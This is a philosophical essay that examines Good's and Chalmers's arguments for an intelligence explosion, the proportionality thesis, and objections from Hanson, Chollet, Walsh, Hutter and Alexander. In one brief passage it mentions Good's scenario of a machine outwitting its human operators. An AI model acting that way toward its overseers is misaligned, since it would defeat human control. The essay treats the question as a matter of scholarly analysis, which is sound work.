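A narrower machine might still succeed if it could get help with what it lacked, as human engineers do from calculators, wind tunnels and colleagues. Good thought even his ultraintelligent machine might as well have a large electronic computer "at its beck and call" for the more formalizable operations, and a large information-retrieval installation, since these would add little to the total cost.

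If people supply the missing abilities, they supply them at human speed, as in the 10% example. This limits the pace of improvement but not necessarily its extent. Suppose that people alone would need five years for each generation of machines. With people doing a tenth of the work, a generation takes at least six months, and 25 generations take at least twelve and a half years. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the final machine has 10.8 times the original design ability. This progress is slower than "explosion" suggests, although unaided people would have needed 125 years. The calculation also assumes that the people can keep up. If their job is to judge the results, it may become harder as the designs become less familiar.

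Automatic tests run faster, and they can replace a designer's understanding as well as its judgement. A designer with no good hypotheses can make many random variants and keep those that score best. Chalmers observes that evolution, the extreme case, produced human-level intelligence without any prior intelligence or forethought, and he allows that it might count as an indirect example of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones. But evolution took billions of years, and its test was survival. A machine that relied on trial and error would need a test that measured design ability, and enough computing power and materials to apply it to many failed designs. Thorstad's physical constraints would then apply to the testing even if the design work took no time.

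The missing abilities could also come from other machines. If the design machine passes statistics problems to one program and physics problems to another, the combined system can do both, and whether "the machine" is narrow depends on where one draws its boundary. The argument concerns the combined system, because that is what produces the successor. Anyone who replies this way therefore gives up much of the narrowness that the thought experiment began with.

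A fairly narrow designer might become less narrow by designing tools for itself. Tools are machines, so designing them falls within the design premise. A machine that is bad at statistics but superb at designing machines could design a statistics program and then use it. It would have to detect that its statistics were bad and recognise a good program, which takes some ability to judge but much less than doing the statistics.

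### One designer and a research community

Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, which matters for Chalmers's claim that the first machine can design something better than itself.

Let p be the best machine that any one person could design alone, and h the best that the whole research community could design. A machine that surpasses every individual designer can design something better than p. But the community designed the machine itself, so the machine may be as good as h, which is presumably far better than p for anything as complicated as a computer. The machine's best design might therefore be no better than the machine itself. To guarantee a better design, the argument needs a machine that surpasses the community that produced it. Surpassing each individual at every other intellectual activity as well would not be enough.

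The machine does have the advantage of starting from a finished design. An engineer who could never design an airliner alone may still improve its wing, because thousands of others have designed the rest. A machine better than any one engineer could improve its own design in the same way. But the community can also improve the design, and it has more people to look for improvements. If the machine finds only what the community would have found a few months later, the next generation arrives slightly sooner, but there is no explosion.

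Copying the machine is a more promising way to close the gap. Suppose that the community does 1,000 times as much design work as its best member would do alone, and that the machine does ten times as much as that member. If the work of copies adds up, 100 of them match the community. If each doubling of the number of copies raises their total work by only 50%, matching the community takes about 2,600. Either number might be affordable, depending on what a copy costs to run.

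People disagree about how well copies of an AI would work together. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume in their model that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that human researchers bring different ideas, training and backgrounds to their work, whereas copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about a machine that duplicates a talented researcher named Ava. The duplicates could retrain and come up with new ideas of their own, whereas a laboratory that hires ordinary engineers draws on a limited pool of talent, so the more it hires, the further their average ability falls below Ava's. The commenter accepted that a few copies might increase output roughly in proportion, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas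 would be "a literal groupthink factory", with her blind spots in everything it did.

Kirk-Giannini's answer relies on the cognitive flexibility of a human-level researcher. Ava's duplicates can come to differ because Ava is a person, who can take up a new field and learn to think in its terms. Copies of a machine superior only at design might not be able to do this, and then they would be a poor substitute for a varied community, however good each was. A general capacity to learn could therefore significantly affect how far design ability rises. But instead of copying itself, the machine could design colleagues that differ from it, if it understood its own methods well enough to know which differences would be useful.

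## Chalmers's version without general intelligence

Good's definition makes the machine superior at both design and everything else, but Chalmers separates the two in his 2010 paper. He first gives the argument in terms of intelligence, then restates it for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. The restated argument needs only a capacity that machines can pass on in growing amounts, such as programming ability, and some other capacity that people care about.

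### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
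4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a lack of interest.

He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second premise relies on "extendible methods", meaning methods of producing intelligence that people can easily improve. Sexual reproduction is not obviously one of them, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be one either, since beyond some point a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent. But if people produced AI with a learning algorithm, they could probably soon improve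 the algorithm.

AI+ is less demanding than Good's ultraintelligent machine. An AI+ system only has to beat the most intelligent human on one measure of intelligence, so it could still be worse than many people at translation if the measure gave translation little weight. Chalmers therefore drops Good's requirement that the machine surpass humans at all intellectual activities. He assumes instead that some measure gives every system an intelligence value, and that systems with higher values are better at designing intelligent systems.

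Chalmers's third premise sets out Good's reasoning as an induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ. The substantive claim is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator can create. This adds a minimum increase in intelligence to Chalmers's informal argument that a machine designed by people can design one better than itself. Each generation is at least δ above the last, so AIₙ is at least n × δ above AI₀.

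With enough generations, this reaches AI++, unless the gap between a human and a superintelligence is too large for any number of equal steps to cover. To rule that out, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio, so that each generation multiplies intelligence by at least the same factor.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the argument is unsound, because a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his definitions exclude such a series, since every increase is at least δ. This is a fair defence of the logic, but it doesn't show that any real series of machines would fit the definitions.

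### How the proportionality thesis could fail

Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument, and he gives several ways it might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Each gain might be smaller than the last, in which case growth could level off. People might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, so the process would never start. Or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

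Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the upper limit of intelligence, and he takes people's ability to program as a sign that they can start the process. He considers diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious" of these obstacles. He responds partly with the comparison with Turing that Thorstad criticises. He also points out that a designer need not improve its designs by small steps, because it may see a promising kind of design quite unlike its current ones and move straight to it.

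Chalmers says much less about the possibility that intelligence and design ability may not increase together, although generality matters most here. A machine could score higher on a broad measure of intelligence because it had a better memory or spoke more languages, without being a better designer. The broader the measure, the more ways there are to raise the score without improving design ability.

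The AI researcher Toby Walsh raised a similar objection, which Yampolskiy quotes and tries to answer in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Walsh accuses believers in a singularity of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. His example is Chalmers's remark that people who had produced AI by machine learning could soon improve the learning algorithm. The example is badly chosen, because the remark supports the second premise, where people do the improving. The objection fits the third premise much better. Yampolskiy replies that Chalmers's proof assumes the proportionality thesis. It does, but this does not answer Walsh, who is in effect denying the thesis.

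On at least one formal measure of intelligence, the thesis fails in the first generation. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks machines by the size of the computable ordinals they know. (Ordinals are numbers that continue the counting sequence past infinity.) A machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code and knows that its mathematical beliefs are true. The designer can then work out an ordinal larger than any the new machine knows, so the new machine is less intelligent. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so a line of such machines would end too. The paper describes a possible way out, in which two machines design a third together and one keeps its part of the code secret from the other.

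This result depends on the designer knowing that its product is truthful, but engineers often build software whose reliability they cannot prove. The measure also differs greatly from what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Chalmers made a comparable reply to Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that ordinary computers can never create systems of a higher computational class. If human brains belong to the same class as ordinary computers, so do the brains of mice and of Einstein, so intelligence can improve greatly within that class.

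For Chalmers's argument, it is enough that the thesis holds for just one class of systems that can keep producing members of the same class, for one value of δ, and for perhaps a hundred generations.

### Intelligence as two capacities

The third section of the 2010 paper has the title "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". Chalmers wrote it for people who think that there are many ways of evaluating a mind and that none of them deserves the name "intelligence". It is also for people who accept the notion for humans but doubt that it applies to machines. He replaces intelligence with particular cognitive capacities that one can compare between systems, and sets three conditions:

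1. There is a self-amplifying capacity, G. Increases in G go along with proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems that have G.
2. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
3. There is a capacity that people care about, H, which is correlated with G. A large enough increase in G always produces a certain small increase in H.

If all three hold and there are no defeaters, G explodes and H explodes with it.

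In his argument, Good uses "intelligence" for both G and H. It is G when the ultraintelligent machine uses it to design a better machine, and H when "the intelligence of man" is left far behind. Because he uses one word for both, he doesn't ask whether design ability brings anything else with it.

In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. He finds it "not unreasonable" to suppose that people can create better programmers than themselves, that these can create better programmers still, and that reasoning improves along with programming. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, likewise says that capacities such as doing science or reasoning about means and ends are enough, and that it "matters not" whether a truly general capacity exists.

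Finding a suitable G is hard, because being good at something rarely makes one good at producing others who are good at it. A great violinist need not be able to train greater ones, and Chalmers doubts that even teaching ability amplifies itself. Many capacities that people care about are probably not self-amplifying either, including doing science, doing philosophy, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Any that are not can explode only if they correlate with something that is.

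### The formal argument

Chalmers ends the section with a short formal version, which uses these definitions:

- A **parameter** gives every cognitive system a positive number. It measures a capacity if a system has a higher number than another exactly when it has more of the capacity.
- G **strictly tracks** H if H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b). A system with twice as much G as another then has at least twice as much H.
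- G **loosely tracks** H if, for every level y, there is a level x such that any system with G above x has H above y. Some system must actually be above x, so that the condition is not empty.
- **G′(x)** is the highest level of G that x can give to a system it creates.
- G is **self-amplifying** relative to x if G′(x) > G(x) and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from x, which are those that x leads to through a chain of creations with ever more G.

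The first premise is that G is self-amplifying relative to people, and the second is that G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from people. To derive the conclusion, let AI₀ stand for people, AI₁ for a system they can create with more G than they have, and δ for G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1.

- By strict tracking, G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).
- People can create AI₁, so G′(AI₀) ≥ G(AI₁).
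- Hence AI₁ can create an AI₂ with G(AI₂) ≥ δ × G(AI₁).
- Repeating this gives G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀).

Since δ is greater than 1, G eventually passes any level, and by the second premise so does H.

Suppose that people have a programming ability of 1 and can write a program with an ability of 1.2. That program can write one with an ability of at least 1.44, and programming ability passes 100 by the 26th generation. If reasoning becomes far superhuman only once programming ability has risen a thousandfold, it does so by the 38th generation. In this case, a fairly weak correlation between programming and reasoning ability delays far superhuman reasoning by only twelve generations.

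Loose tracking also allows much weaker correlations. Suppose reasoning ability starts at 1 and rises by 1 every time programming ability grows tenfold. If programming ability grows by 20% a generation, reasoning ability takes 114 generations to reach ten times its starting level and 1,251 to reach a hundred times. Programming ability explodes, while reasoning ability gains the same small amount in every generation. Chalmers's formal conclusion is only that H becomes arbitrarily high, which is weaker than his informal statement that H "will explode" with G.

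The definition of a parameter causes another problem. Suppose design ability goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and so on, never reaching 2. Scoring each machine by 1/(2 − ability) instead gives 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling in every generation. These scores rank the machines in the same order, so by the definition they measure the same capacity, and design ability counts as self-amplifying even though it has almost stopped improving. Chalmers mentions in brackets that one might also require the numbers to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense", and this example shows that the argument needs that requirement.

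Chalmers lists several ways to weaken the premises. In one, G and H are *jointly* self-amplifying, which means that neither has to amplify itself alone, but high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. This requires less than superiority at everything but more than superiority only at design. If designing machines takes statistics and experimental judgement as well as programming, a machine could need all three to improve its successors without needing medicine or poetry.

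### From design ability to other abilities

An increase in G can lead to an increase in H in two ways. The simpler is for both to increase in the same system. Finding an error in a program involves working out what follows from a set of assumptions, so a machine that becomes better at programming may also become better at other reasoning. Each machine in the series would then have both abilities.

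The other way is for G to correlate with H′, the capacity to create systems that have H. Taking happiness as H, Chalmers thinks it implausible that good designers are happier than bad ones, but somewhat more plausible that they are better at creating happy systems. These systems could be the next designers or what he calls "offshoots", which do not have to design anything.

People who build chess programs already create systems that outperform them. None of the engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could have beaten Kasparov in a match, and many programmers today lose to chess programs they wrote. Their skill at chess, H, is modest, but their capacity to create a chess player, H′, is superhuman. The programs are offshoots in Chalmers's sense, because they play chess but do not design anything.

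The definition of G does not guarantee this second correlation either. G only has to come with an ability to create systems with G, and a machine might be excellent at designing machines that design other machines but poor at designing one that plays chess. Chalmers considers a correlation with H′ more plausible than one with H itself. The case of Deep Blue partly supports this, since its engineers relied largely on programming and chip design skills that are useful for many other machines. But they also had help from grandmasters, so they did not rely on general design skill alone.

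If H rises with G in the same system, a single machine may surpass people at both design and reasoning. If only H′ rises, people may instead face many specialised machines, none of which surpasses them at much. Good's 1970 scenario, in which a machine outwits its human operators, would then require either a machine that combined the abilities or a designer that used its products as advisers. The second case also requires the designer to choose to build the specialised machines, whereas in the first case the extra ability is a by-product.

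### Recognising success at a missing skill

A designer that lacks a skill has to find out whether its product has it. This is easy in chess because the rules determine who wins. Someone who plays badly can have two versions of a program play a thousand games and keep the one that wins more, without understanding any of the moves. Mathematics is similar where a computer can check a proof line by line.

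Skill in medicine is harder to check, because a trial of a new treatment may take years, however quickly the machine designed it. In philosophy, there is often no agreed result to check, so a designer with no talent for it would find it hard to distinguish a system with deep insights from one that merely wrote convincingly. Happiness may be the worst case, because a designer that selected machines for reporting that they were happy might end up only with machines that were good at giving such reports.

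The designer could leave the judging to people, at human speed, or build a machine to do it. If it built a machine, the designer would need to know whether that machine judged well, and building a second machine to evaluate the first would raise the same problem. The designer can stop adding judges once it has one whose verdicts it can check. For example, it could test a machine that predicts the outcomes of court cases on old cases whose outcomes it already knows.

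So the correlation between G and H′ is probably strongest for skills where success is quick and easy to measure. Through this route, an explosion in design ability might bring gains in chess and parts of mathematics long before gains in wisdom or diplomacy. Skills that are hard to test could still improve as a by-product of better design, but the designer would have trouble confirming the improvement.

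### Correlations within one type of system

Chalmers replaces the generality premise with a claim about correlations. Good could assign his machine every other ability by definition, but Chalmers has to make the case for each ability separately. He expects intelligence to correlate better with calculation than with wisdom, depending on how one measures it, and calls the general extent of such correlations a "substantive open question". He suspects that enough capacities correlate with design ability to make any explosion an interesting one.

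He also points out that the correlations need to hold only within one type of system. For example, programming and legal reasoning might improve together in neural networks trained on large amounts of text, but not in other kinds of program. A series of these networks, each designing a better one of the same type, would still become good at law.

Every system in the line has to be of the same type, though. Chalmers requires only that each system be *able* to create a better one of the same type, not that it will. A network trying to build the best possible programmer might choose a quite different design. Programming ability would keep rising, but there would no longer be any reason to expect legal reasoning to rise with it. To improve both, a system might have to build a worse programmer in each generation than it otherwise could.

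Most of what is known about such correlations comes from humans. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends speaking loosely of a general ability, using the example of physical strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the writer's grandmother on practically any test. Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger might each beat the other on some tests, but the results agree often enough for the word "strength" to be useful.

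Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect machines to be much less uniform, with superhuman abilities in some domains and subhuman abilities in others. Even within one domain, a system may combine superhuman insights with errors that few humans would make. They note that language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that this doesn't show the models have human-level general intelligence, because such tests at best correlate with wider abilities in humans. They also discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" systems, which are superhuman in restricted applications and far below people elsewhere. A machine that surpassed people only at design would be an extreme example of a savant system.

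The strength example does not help much with machines. The people in it all have human bodies, in which the same training and hormones strengthen many muscles at once, but two machines may have nothing comparable that raises many abilities together. The example also works best when the gap is large and the comparison is familiar, and an intelligence explosion would produce systems far outside the range where anyone has observed the correlations. Still, a machine that makes strange mistakes can be improving at reasoning overall, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples do not refute Chalmers. He needs only loose correlations, in one type of system, with capacities worth caring about.

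Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless one can rank minds on a single scale, because otherwise a graph of its growth would have nothing to plot on the vertical axis. Chalmers reduces this problem by plotting a narrower capacity, G, but he does not remove it. Even programming ability is a mixture of skills, including writing fast code, finding errors and planning large systems. If one machine is better at planning and another at finding errors, which has more G depends on how much weight each skill is given.

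### Hutter, the 2012 reply and later critics

Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis but says in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence. Hutter summarises Chalmers's reasoning as follows: something like intelligence exists, many cognitive capacities correlate with it, those capacities might explode, and so intelligence might explode too. This summary brings back the notion of intelligence, which Chalmers had removed from his restated argument, where G and H correlate with each other.

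The complaint is that the argument gives no idea of what a society of ultraintelligent beings would be like. Hutter imagines a virtual world so advanced that it looks like random noise from outside, as perfectly compressed information does. If everything in that world sped up uniformly, its inhabitants might not notice any change. He asks whether an explosion has happened if nobody inside or outside it experiences one.

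This question concerns the argument's conclusion, not its premises. Naming a specific H answers part of it. If H is the ability to prove theorems or find drugs, outsiders can check the proofs and take the drugs, whatever the virtual world looks like to them. Hutter's own remedy is a formal theory of intelligence. He and Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Adopting that definition here would put generality back into the argument.

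The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 contributions on Chalmers's paper. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers expresses "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thinks the success of his arguments may depend largely on it. He uses the idea behind the third section to answer some of them. Susan Greenfield had objected that intelligence involves understanding and is more than information-processing. Chalmers answers that understanding can replace intelligence in his argument, because systems with greater understanding will be able to create systems with greater understanding still. He assumes, without arguing for it, that understanding is self-amplifying. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that any measure people devised would be too human-centred. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something people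 care about, which is all he requires of H.

In the same reply Chalmers offers a fallback in case the proportionality thesis fails. Even without better algorithms, he says, speed and numbers could produce something close to AI++. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. This fallback requires more generality than the argument it replaces. The Manhattan Project combined physics, chemistry, engineering and administration, and a machine that was good only at designing machines could not do the same work merely by running faster.

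Thorstad grants in a 2024 footnote that the argument could perhaps be restated without general intelligence. His objections to the growth assumptions apply to the restated version too, and he adds evidence that did not exist in 2010. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that relate the size of an AI model, its training data and its computing power to its errors in prediction. Thorstad says that, on the leading estimates, performance improves less than proportionately with these inputs, which is not enough for Chalmers's argument. But the proportionality thesis is about how a designer's ability affects the ability of what it designs. A better designer might find a training method that gets more out of the same data and computing power, and we can't infer much from a scaling law for one method about how often that would happen.

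## Parallel arguments used to test Good's reasoning

One way to test an argument is to keep its form and change its subject. If the new argument has true premises and a false conclusion, the form is invalid. Critics have tested Good's argument this way, replacing machine intelligence with teaching, tools or "betterness". Others have objected to individual steps in the argument.

### The superteacher

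A teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley offered the closest parallel, which Chalmers printed in his 2012 reply. A superteacher is a teacher whom people have taught to surpass "the teaching activities of any existing teacher however competent". Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers. There would then "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, which would leave the results of current education far behind.

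This definition leaves out Good's word "all", but that makes little difference. A superteacher would only need to be better at teaching teachers to be able to teach better teachers, and could still be very bad at teaching algebra or the violin. The parallel therefore has an equivalent of the design-only version of Good's argument.

The premises of that narrower version are probably true. At any time somebody is presumably the best teacher of teachers, and other people taught that person, yet no explosion has followed. A defender of Good could point out that the narrower definition also drops Good's word "far", and that the best teacher of teachers may be only slightly ahead. But Chalmers's induction can start from a small lead, as long as every later generation gains at least as much.

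Chalmers finds two weak points in the parallel argument about teaching. First, it is unclear whether people can train a superteacher, because no simple extension of ordinary teacher training obviously produces one. Second, the proportionality thesis may not hold for teaching. A teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns.

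His second point is that each teacher could surpass the last without an explosion. Suppose that a pupil's eventual skill is the average of the pupil's talent and the teacher's skill. If the first teacher has a skill of 50 and every pupil has a talent of 60, the first pupil reaches 55. That pupil teaches the next, who reaches 57.5, and the one after reaches 58.75. Each later pupil improves on the last by a smaller amount, and none passes 60.

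Chalmers allows that designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects. It clearly differs in one of them, because a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain, while a designer of machines can also change the equivalent of the brain, which in the example would raise the talent of 60. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mentions another difference in a 2013 report reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Human scientists need years of schooling, mostly to learn what others already know, but a copied machine would need none.

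Both differences depend on how much of its successor the machine controls, not on whether the machine is good at many things. A machine that could only retrain a fixed type of network on fixed hardware would be in much the same position as the teacher.

### Tools that improve tools

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a parallel that doesn't mention general intelligence. He said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Aiding can run in a cycle, with A aiding B, B aiding C and C aiding A. A set of tools may improve quickly when the cycles are short and the aid is strong. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that finds such a set, keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own tool developers more productive, repeating this until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would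 convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

UberTool resembles the design-only version, except that people do part of the designing. Whether its cycle produces runaway growth depends on how much improving one tool helps improve the next. Suppose that making tool A 10% better makes it possible to improve tool B by 5%, then tool C by 2.5%, then A again by 1.25%. The gains soon fade, and A ends up less than 12% better than it started. If each 10% improvement made it possible to improve the next tool by 10%, A would gain another 10% on every circuit.

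Hanson thinks the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers as a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. His team built many of them, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. According to Hanson, the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He doubts that a few more key insights would have helped much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

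Yudkowsky replied that the difference lies in what he calls recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. The reply is reasonable, though limited, because a better mouse helped Engelbart's programmers work without changing their brains, whereas a machine that designs its successor replaces the designer.

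This doesn't refute Hanson's point about small insights, since the new designer still has to find them. Yudkowsky's 2013 report offers a partial answer. He argues that human science is inefficient because scientists have to communicate by speech and spend much of their time on other things. He therefore suspects, though he hasn't measured it, that a machine could match the relevant human effort with far less computing power than a count of human brains suggests.

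Engelbart's team is a useful test of the design-only version because it concentrated on improving its own tools and no explosion followed. But it is only one case, and the team ran out of money. If the missing insights come from people using tools for other work, such as accountancy or medicine, a machine confined to design would lack them too. This problem affects tools for designing tools less, because their designers are also their users.

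### Betterness

Hanson's later post, "The Betterness Explosion" (June 21, 2011), targets generality. Hanania lists it among Hanson's main pieces on AI alignment in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes him equating a "comprehensive theory of intelligence" with a "comprehensive theory of betterness". Hanson says that theories of betterness can exist but "are unlikely to add great power".

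If Good's argument were about betterness instead of intelligence, it would go roughly as follows. Suppose someone discovers a theory of how to make anything better. That includes theories, so the theory can improve itself. The improved theory can do so again, and soon everything is far better.

The mistake in the parallel argument is to assume that one theory could improve tea, cars and planets, when "better" is a label for many changes that have little in common. If "intelligence" is also a label for many separate skills, no single discovery will improve all of them. A machine could still surpass people at everything, but its builders would have to improve it one skill at a time, and progress on one skill would give little reason to expect progress on the rest.

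A commenter on Overcoming Bias calls the comparison ridiculous, arguing that no shared mechanism makes both a car and a girlfriend better. But the commenter thinks there could well be mechanisms that support every kind of intelligent behaviour, and that improving those would improve every kind. The two sides therefore disagree about whether such mechanisms exist, and the commenter gives no evidence that they do.

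Another commenter thinks improvement doesn't require a comprehensive theory. If something equivalent to a brain ran on a computer, people could add some neurons, see whether it got better at mazes, and keep the changes that worked. Trial and error would avoid the need for a theory, but the skills would be just as separate as before, so extra neurons might help with mazes without helping with language.

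The design-only version avoids the original objection because it doesn't assume that all abilities improve together. The problem remains on a smaller scale, because designing machines also takes several skills, such as forming hypotheses and judging experiments. If these skills improve separately, each generation needs more separate discoveries. That would slow the process, but it wouldn't stop it if better experiments led to better hypotheses and vice versa, as in a cycle of tools that improve one another.

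### Chollet on specialised intelligence

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning software, rejected generality more directly in a 2017 essay first titled *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and later retitled *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quotes and answers it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works.

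Chollet argues that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He is responding to the view, which he attributes to his opponents, that a "seed AI" slightly better than people at general problem-solving will start designing better AIs. He says that a Go program is good at Go, an octopus is good at being an octopus, and human intelligence is "specialized in the problem of being human". He also argues that intelligence depends on its situation. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence.

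For the first claim, he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if all eight possible sequences of three coin flips are equally likely, no rule for guessing the third flip from the first two is right more than half the time, because each opening pair is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another.

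The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky explains why it has so little bearing on the real world, where some patterns are far more common than others. He compares several ways of predicting a coin that may be biased:

- One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others.
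- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. Its estimate gets close to 73% after a couple of hundred flips of the same coin, and it can learn any other bias too.
- A person can also notice that the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule cannot.

In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. Yudkowsky adds that people, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon, although neither evolved to do so.

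A simpler reason the theorem does not apply to Good's premise is that an ultraintelligent machine only has to surpass people at human intellectual activities, which are a tiny part of all possible problems. If the theorem ruled out superiority at those activities, it would also rule out one person being a better engineer than another.

Chollet's claim that intelligent systems are always specialised is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky shows that one system can be more general than another, but not that any single system could surpass people at everything. Even if Chollet is right, a machine might specialise in designing machines, so his objection doesn't refute the version of Good's argument that requires a machine to surpass people only at that task.

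Yudkowsky's answer to the octopus example suggests how such a machine could get around its limitations. Even if the part of the human brain that controls movement could never adapt to eight arms, people could use machine learning to build a program to control the arms. He considers this the case most like a seed AI.

A machine's dependence on its situation could be a bigger problem for the design-only version, because a designer cut off from laboratories and earlier engineering might achieve very little. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any person, without studying human games. But the rules of Go are enough to determine which moves win, while a machine designing chips could not tell from the rules of engineering which ones will overheat and would have to learn that from experiments or people. Chalmers gave a more general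 answer to a similar objection from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen. He said that if a body and a culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can give the machine both, or simulate them. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the project larger and perhaps slower.

### Walsh on improving one's own ability

Toby Walsh expects machines to surpass human intelligence, but not to improve explosively. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) says the argument "confuses intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve your intelligence", which he considers one of the strongest objections to it. He observes that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but that better speech recognition had not improved deep learning. Improvements to deep learning had come from people, with difficulty. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular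 task than at learning in general.

The speech example shows that a machine can have one of the two abilities without the other, but it doesn't show that a machine cannot have both. Nobody had trained those networks to do research on learning algorithms. A machine superior at designing machines would have been built for that work, so doing its task would largely be the same as improving machines. The two could still differ, because a machine might be excellent at designing networks that use a fixed training method but unable to improve the method.

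In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Roman Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent system is by definition "superior to human performance in all domains", and AI research is one of those domains. This is Good's own inference, and the word "all" matters here. Walsh's objection applies to a machine that is good at many tasks, because AI research might not be among them, but not to a machine that is better than people at every task.

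Yampolskiy recognises that the reply doesn't establish that there will be an explosion. He says such a system will improve intelligence if intelligence can be improved, but whether it can be is speculation, so he calls Walsh's objection "probably the strongest" of the six in Walsh's paper. The definition also can't show that anybody will build a machine superior in all domains. If AI research is the hardest domain for machines, they will surpass people at nearly everything else first, and Walsh's objection will hold until they surpass people at AI research too.

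Walsh and Yampolskiy also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh points to gains that halve each time, and Yampolskiy points to gains that shrink more slowly and add up without limit, but neither pattern would produce an explosion.

### Alexander's formal result

Samuel Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks machines by the computable ordinals they know. By this measure, a designer that knows a machine's code, and knows that the machine is truthful, always ranks above it, because the designer can write a program listing every ordinal the machine recognises and use the list to define a larger one. Alexander's machines are highly idealised, since they neither observe the world nor act on it, and have infinite time to list what they know. He concludes only that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion". He also proves,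 without relying on this measure, that there is no infinite series of machines in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next. However, this second result does not limit the length of a finite series, and an explosion might need only a hundred generations.

### Which premise each objection affects

| Objection | Step it attacks | Counts against the generality premise? | Counts against the design premise? |
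|---|---|---|---|
| The superteacher | Gains stay as large in every generation | No | No |
| Hanson's tools | Gains return to the designer at full strength | No | No |
| Hanson's betterness | One kind of improvement raises every ability | Yes | No |
| Chollet on specialisation | One system can be good at everything | Yes | No |
| Chollet on situation | A designer can improve machines without outside help | Only if the machine is cut off from the world | Only if the machine is cut off from the world |
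| Walsh | Ability at tasks brings the ability to improve it | No | Yes |
| Alexander | A designer can create something more intelligent than itself | No | No |

Dropping the generality premise avoids the objections about betterness and specialisation, but it also rules out Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh. Good derives the machine's superiority at design from its superiority at all intellectual activities. Anyone who defends the design-only version must either assume superiority at design or point to a machine that has it.

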